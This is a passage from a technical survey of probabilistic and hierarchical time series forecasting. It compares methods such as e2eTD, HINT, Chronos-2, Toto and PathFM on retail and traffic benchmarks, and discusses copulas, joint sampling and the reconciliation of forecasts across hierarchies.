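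The results also show that top-down forecasting needs good shares. ARIMA with fixed historical shares was the best classical method on M5, but on Favorita it scored 0.4945, far worse than bottom-up ARIMA's 0.1392. Using historical shares in the Dirichlet model raised its error on Favorita by 22%, and removing the attention between products raised it by 14%.

Another experiment, on point forecasts only, supports training for coherence from the start. It reconciled the output of FEDformer, a transformer that forecasts all the series, in four ways. All four increased the average error on M5. On Favorita, three did, and only a method that learns its adjustments from past errors reduced it. The Dirichlet model's medians were more accurate than every version of FEDformer's forecasts, but the model is a different network, so coherence may not be the reason.

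### e2eTD and very large hierarchies

Zambon and colleagues tested e2eTD on much larger versions of M5 and Favorita, with about 43,000 and 310,000 series. They included only methods that can run on a laptop at this scale, which ruled out HierE2E and the Dirichlet model.

The weighted scaled pinball loss averages the quantile loss over nine levels from 0.5% to 99.5%. It divides each series' loss by the typical error of a forecast that repeats the previous day's value. On M5, it also gives more weight to products with higher revenue. Scores on this measure can't be compared with scaled CRPS scores.

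| Method | M5, all levels | M5, bottom level | Favorita, all levels | Favorita, bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2eTD | 0.164 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.436 | 0.310 | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Past sales on all days | 0.450 | 0.312 | 0.215 | 0.238 |
| Historical shares, independent products | 0.215 | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| Last week's sales, reconciled | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0.251 | 0.375 |
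| HINT (neural network) | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.504 |

e2eTD has the lowest average error on both datasets. On M5 it would have finished 11th of 892 teams in the original competition. Entrants had to forecast the test period before anyone could see it, however, while Zambon and colleagues worked with data that had long been public.

On Favorita, a forecast that reuses past sales from the same weekday has an error only 7% higher than e2eTD's. It requires no model and is automatically coherent because past sales add up across the hierarchy. This makes it a useful baseline for any retail test, and CLOVER and the Dirichlet model should also have to beat it.

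On M5, the method that treats products as independent has an error 12% higher than e2eTD's for single products but 65% higher for total sales. This is another example of the effect of ignoring dependence, though part of the gap may have other causes, since e2eTD also combines forecasts from several levels.

HINT is the model in this test most similar to the Poisson mixture, because Zambon and colleagues gave it a Poisson mixture as its output. It did fairly well on M5 but came last on Favorita. They used 10 scenarios in the mixture, as HINT's developers recommend. But Olivares and colleagues found that their own model kept improving on Favorita up to 100 scenarios, where its error was 15% lower than at 10. HINT might therefore have done better with a larger mixture, but it was so far behind that this alone would probably not have closed the gap.

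### Computing cost

The neural models mostly ran on data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Négiar and colleagues used one Nvidia V100 for CLOVER, with at most 2,000 training steps on the smaller datasets and 80,000 on Favorita. The Google paper also used one V100. Olivares and colleagues used two for Traffic and Tourism-L and four for Favorita. Memory limited both CLOVER and the Poisson mixture, and their developers expected more factors or scenarios to improve the Favorita forecasts.

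Zambon and colleagues measured running times on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The table gives the median of seven runs, in minutes.

| Method | M5 | Favorita |
|---|---|---|
| e2eTD | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Past sales on the same weekday | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Past sales on all days | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Historical shares, independent products | 6.0 | 30.2 |
| Last week's sales, reconciled | 0.5 | 40.0 |
| HINT, with the laptop's GPU | 2.0 | 3.8 |

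HINT is faster than e2eTD on both datasets, so neural networks aren't necessarily slow at this scale. However, HINT was the only method to use a GPU, and its speed is of little use on Favorita, where its forecasts were the least accurate. e2eTD spends about 70% of its time on M5 forecasting the upper-level series, while on Favorita it spends most of its time splitting the totals among products.

Reconciliation slows down sharply as the number of series grows, even in a simple form that ignores correlations between forecast errors. It took half a minute on M5 and 40 minutes on Favorita, which has about seven times as many series. HierE2E would face a similar problem because its projection matrix has one row and one column for every series. For the full M5 hierarchy, the matrix has 1.8 billion entries and takes up 7.3 GB at 32-bit precision. For Favorita, it would need 384 GB. An implementation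 can avoid storing the whole matrix, but it would still have to project every sample at every training step.

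## Pretrained forecasting models and the joint distribution, 2024 to 2026

DeepVAR is trained on the series it forecasts, whereas a pretrained forecaster, also called a time series foundation model, is trained beforehand on a large collection of other datasets. The user gives it the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without changing the network's weights, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) contrasts this with the older routine, in which a researcher estimates a model for each application and re-estimates it as new data arrive. Many pretrained models now take several series as input together, as DeepVAR does, but nearly all output a separate marginal distribution for each series.

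### Attention across series

Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, explain that it cuts each series into patches of 16 consecutive values and turns every patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through two alternating kinds of layer. Time attention combines the patches of one series, and group attention combines patches from different series that cover the same period. In simplified form, group attention updates the vector $h_{i,p}$ for series i and patch p as follows:

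$$h_{i,p} \leftarrow h_{i,p} + \sum_{j \in \text{group}} a_{ij,p}\, W h_{j,p}.$$

The weights $a_{ij,p}$ are positive and sum to 1 over the group. The network computes them from the vectors, and all series share the matrix W. Because no parameter is specific to one series, the network doesn't need retraining when a customer joins or leaves, whereas DeepVAR does.

DeepVAR learns relationships between series during training, for example that traffic on road A reaches road B an hour later. Chronos-2 has to infer them from the history supplied with each request. To train it to do this, Ansari and colleagues generated about 12 million artificial multivariate series. Some are linked within the same time step and others with a delay. Some are also sums of other series, so the training data includes totals alongside their parts.

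Moirai, from Salesforce, instead joins all the series into one long sequence, with learned adjustments that indicate whether two patches come from the same series, according to *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Every patch can attend directly to every other patch. In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) object that this makes the sequence very long and leaves less room for each series' history. With 100 series of 128 patches each, Moirai's method compares about 164 million pairs of patches in each layer, while one time layer and one group layer together compare 2.9 million.

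Most newer models therefore process the time direction and the series direction separately. Toto, from the monitoring company Datadog, originally had 11 time layers for each layer across series. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) chose this ratio by testing, and their paper *This Time is Different* says that relationships over time often matter more than those between series. Google's TimesFM could process only one series at a time until Jain and Sen (2026) added attention across series in *TimesFM-3*. TiRex-2 replaces time attention with a recurrent network, so it carries a running state forward as DeepVAR does.

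### Joint input with separate outputs

| Model | How it reads several series | Output | Are samples linked across series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai (2024) | One long sequence | A mixture distribution for each value | No |
| Toto 1.0 (2025) | Mostly time layers, some across series | A mixture distribution for each value, sampled patch by patch | Only after the first patch |
| Chronos-2 (2025) | Alternating layers | 21 quantiles | No |
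| Toto 2.0 (2026) | Alternating layers | 9 quantiles | No |
| TiRex-2 (2026) | Recurrent over time, attention across series | Quantiles | No |
| TimesFM-3 (2026) | Alternating layers | 9 quantiles | No |
| PathFM (2026) | Alternating layers | Complete joint samples | Yes |

Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, trained the first Moirai model by maximizing the likelihood of its mixture distribution. A mixture links series only if they all share the same component, as in the Poisson mixture model, where the components are wet and dry weeks. Moirai has a separate mixture for each value, so its mixtures do not link the series.

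Toto 1.0 works like a DeepVAR with a diagonal covariance. It draws a patch of 64 values for each series and feeds the draws back in, so one series' draws can affect the others only from the second patch onward. With hourly data, the series are therefore independent for the first 64 hours of the forecast.

*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the mixture with quantiles because the mixture became numerically unstable in larger models. It predicts all future steps at once. For very long forecasts it can work in blocks, but it then feeds back each block's median instead of a random draw, so this adds no dependence between the sampled values.

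The quantile loss, like the average CRPS, scores each series separately, so training on it can't teach a model how series move together. Attention across series can still improve the marginals, for example by raising the forecast for road B when road A is busy. By contrast, PyTorch Forecasting's "DeepVAR" processes each series separately but outputs a joint distribution. Ansari and colleagues state that Chronos-2 provides no joint distribution and can't generate linked sample paths by itself.

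### What quantiles leave open about a total

Suppose a model forecasts the same quantiles for two shops, with a 10th percentile of 10 units, a 20th of 20, and so on. Each shop's sales are then spread evenly between 0 and 100. The 90th percentile of their total depends on how the shops move together:

| Dependence between the shops | 90th percentile of the total |
|---|---|
| Always opposite | 100 |
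| Independent | 155 |
| Always together | 180 |

The 90th percentile of the total can be anywhere from 90 to 190, a wider range than these cases cover. It reaches 190 if both shops sell more than 90 units in the same tenth of cases and, within those cases, one shop's sales rise as the other's fall. So adding the two shops' 90th percentiles doesn't even give a safe upper limit.

If only one total matters, the user can add up the past values and give the model the total as another series. The model then produces quantiles for the total directly. This becomes impractical when a planner needs many different totals or chooses them later. The direct forecast also may not match the forecasts for the parts.

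### Restoring the links afterwards

One remedy reuses past forecast errors. The program runs the model on earlier dates and stores the errors of all series on each date as one vector. It then adds a randomly chosen vector to the new forecast to produce a sample. If the forecasts for two shops are 60 and 45, and the errors in the chosen vector are +5 and +3, the sample is 65 and 48. This preserves the dependence between the series' errors, but it replaces the model's own quantiles with the spread of past errors.

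A copula keeps the quantiles and adds only the dependence between series. The program converts the model's past errors to a bell-curve scale, as GP-Copula does with past values, and estimates their correlations. It then uses those correlations to draw one value for each shop, such as 1.28 and 0.84. These values are at the 90% and 80% quantiles, so in the example with evenly spread sales, the shops sell 90 and 80 units, or 170 in total.

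The same method can link time steps. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) use a correlation that weakens as two steps get further apart. They run the pretrained model only once, and report realistic correlations with much less computation than sampling step by step.

A third method, the Schaake shuffle from weather forecasting, rearranges samples to match the ranks of past observations. If umbrellas and raincoats both sold best in the same past week, the shuffle puts the highest umbrella sample and the highest raincoat sample in the same scenario.

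Choi and colleagues, whose copula for dependence between series improved the variogram score by 4.7%, also tested a copula for dependence over time and a version of the shuffle on three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. With 100 samples, the copula for dependence over time improved the variogram score for pairs of time steps by 21.6%. The shuffle improved this score by 20.1% and the score for pairs of series by 3.9%. A copula for both kinds of dependence improved the time-step score on all 14 datasets and the between-series score on 11. The gains also appeared when the models took all the series as input together, so joint input doesn't make up for producing the outputs separately.

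Choi and colleagues estimated correlations from past values instead of past errors. This avoids running the model on earlier dates, but past values also share daily and seasonal patterns that the model may already have predicted.

Yao and colleagues used past errors from four forecast windows per task. The table gives path skill and the variogram score between series. Path skill comes from fps-bench and mostly reflects dependence over time. Higher is better, and a score of zero matches a forecast that repeats the previous season. The variogram score covers 35 tasks, and lower is better.

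| Model | Path skill: independent | Always together | Fitted copula | Between series: independent | Always together | Fitted copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.470 | 0.443 | 0.508 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.147 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.487 | 0.459 | 0.524 | 0.145 | 0.161 | 0.142 |
| Toto 2.0 | 0.426 | 0.415 | 0.477 | 0.156 | 0.174 | 0.153 |

The fitted copulas reduced the typical error on fps-bench by 7% to 9%, but improved the score between series by less than 2%. Assuming that all series rise and fall together was about 11% worse than assuming they are independent.

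With hundreds of series, a few past forecasts are also too little data to estimate every correlation in the copula separately, which is the problem DeepVAR's low-rank covariance was meant to solve. Choi and colleagues' tasks had only 3 to 28 series each, so the results provide little evidence of how the copula would perform on several hundred.

### A pretrained model with joint output

Yao and colleagues' own model, PathFM, outputs joint samples directly. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. In training, the program blends random noise Z with the real future values Y,

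$$X_t = (1-t)Z + tY, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction Y − Z. If the noise is 0.5 and the scaled value is 2, the halfway point is 1.25 and the correct output is 1.5. The network receives the blended values of all series and future steps at once, so it can learn how they depend on each other. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions.

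Generating samples normally takes many small steps, so Yao and colleagues trained a second version of the model that needs only one or two. It generates 32 joint samples of 288 steps in 52 milliseconds on a modest GPU. Chronos-2 takes about 22 milliseconds for samples that are not drawn jointly.

PathFM has a path skill of 0.539, higher than any model in the table, including those with a fitted copula. Between series, it is barely better than TimesFM-3 with a copula (0.1419 against 0.1420). PathFM achieves these scores without estimating anything from the task's past errors. But direct sampling doesn't guarantee good joint forecasts. Toto 1.0's own samples had a path skill of only 0.230, well below that of independent samples from the quantile models.

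### Does reading series together improve accuracy?

Ansari and colleagues retrained Chronos-2 with group attention switched off, so that no information could pass between series. Their skill scores imply that the full model's quantile loss was about 6% lower than this version's on fev-bench, 3% lower on a benchmark of mostly short series, and 2% lower on GIFT-Eval. Jain and Sen also found that TimesFM-3 ranked better on three benchmarks when it had access to other series.

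These gains combine the effects of related series' histories and of inputs with known future values, such as planned promotions. Many fev-bench tasks include such inputs, which can help far more than the history of a related series. In a test on 1,582 German river basins, adding rainfall, temperature and sunlight data raised Chronos-2's median score from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The data included the actual weather during the forecast year, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

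Two other tests by Ansari and colleagues isolate the effect better. For 110 components of German consumer prices, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when given each component alone. When given related product groups together, it beat the best of those methods in most cases at 3 and 12 months ahead. For respiratory illness in 31 European countries, giving the model the countries' data together improved forecasts more than one week ahead.

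Processing unrelated series together can also make forecasts worse. Chronos-2 turns off information sharing between separate series by default, and Ansari and colleagues recommend testing both settings on past data.

### Do pretrained forecasts add up?

Separate quantile forecasts don't generally add up across a hierarchy, but giving the model the series jointly brings them closer to doing so. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2's mean forecast for each aggregate with the sum of its mean forecasts for the bottom series. If the direct forecast for a state is 100 and the forecasts for its regions sum to 96, the gap is 4%.

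| Dataset | Average gap, each series read alone | Average gap, all series read together |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism (89 series) | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Tourism-L (555 series) | 15.2% | 4.4% |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that group attention learns part of the hierarchy without being given it. The artificial totals in the training data probably help. The remaining gaps matter for planning, and the test covers means but not samples.

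Forecasts for the aggregate series came from drawing 100 samples for the bottom series and summing them, which made the forecasts add up exactly. Chronos-2 then had the lowest median quantile loss on both datasets, ahead of HierE2E, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. But more than half of the series in each dataset are bottom series, and summing doesn't change their forecasts, so the median mostly reflects accuracy on single series.

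Ansari and colleagues also don't specify whether they drew the samples independently for each series or used the same random number for all of them. Using the same number would spread the totals far more widely. They don't compare the summed forecasts with the direct ones, so the effect of reconciliation on accuracy is unclear.

Other reconciliation methods work too, because they need only the forecasts, not the model. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026) describes software that accepts forecasts from any source, and tests the software on the full Walmart hierarchy. It notes that reconciliation always makes forecasts add up but improves them only under certain mathematical conditions. Reconciliation could make a pretrained model's forecasts less accurate, as late projection did for DeepVAR in Utkarsh and colleagues' tests.

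### When to train a model on one's own series

For forecasting single series, the evidence favors pretrained models. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's quantile loss was about 22% lower than that of the best network trained separately for each task, even though those networks had up to 24 hours of training. DeepAR was among the models Chronos-2 beat.

None of these tests includes DeepVAR. The 2019 datasets can't easily provide a fair comparison with Chronos-2, because its training data includes the electricity and taxi data. A comparison with Toto 2.0 would be fairer, since its base models were not trained on any public datasets.

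Training on a user's own data can still be worthwhile. In the river test, a group of LSTM networks trained on the same basins scored 0.90, compared with 0.68 for Chronos-2. The LSTMs also used facts about each basin, such as soil and elevation, which Chronos-2 can't use. But Chronos-2 matched them after further training on the river data, so the result favors adapting a pretrained model over building a DeepVAR.

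The strongest remaining case for DeepVAR is forecasting the joint distribution of a large, stable set of closely linked series with a long history. Ansari and colleagues say that the benefits of processing series jointly extend to roughly 256 series, and that Chronos-2 best captures delayed relationships of up to about 30 time steps. An hourly DeepVAR can use the values of 963 road sensors from exactly a week (168 steps) earlier and output a covariance matrix for all of them. No one has yet tested whether this beats either PathFM or a pretrained model with a fitted copula.
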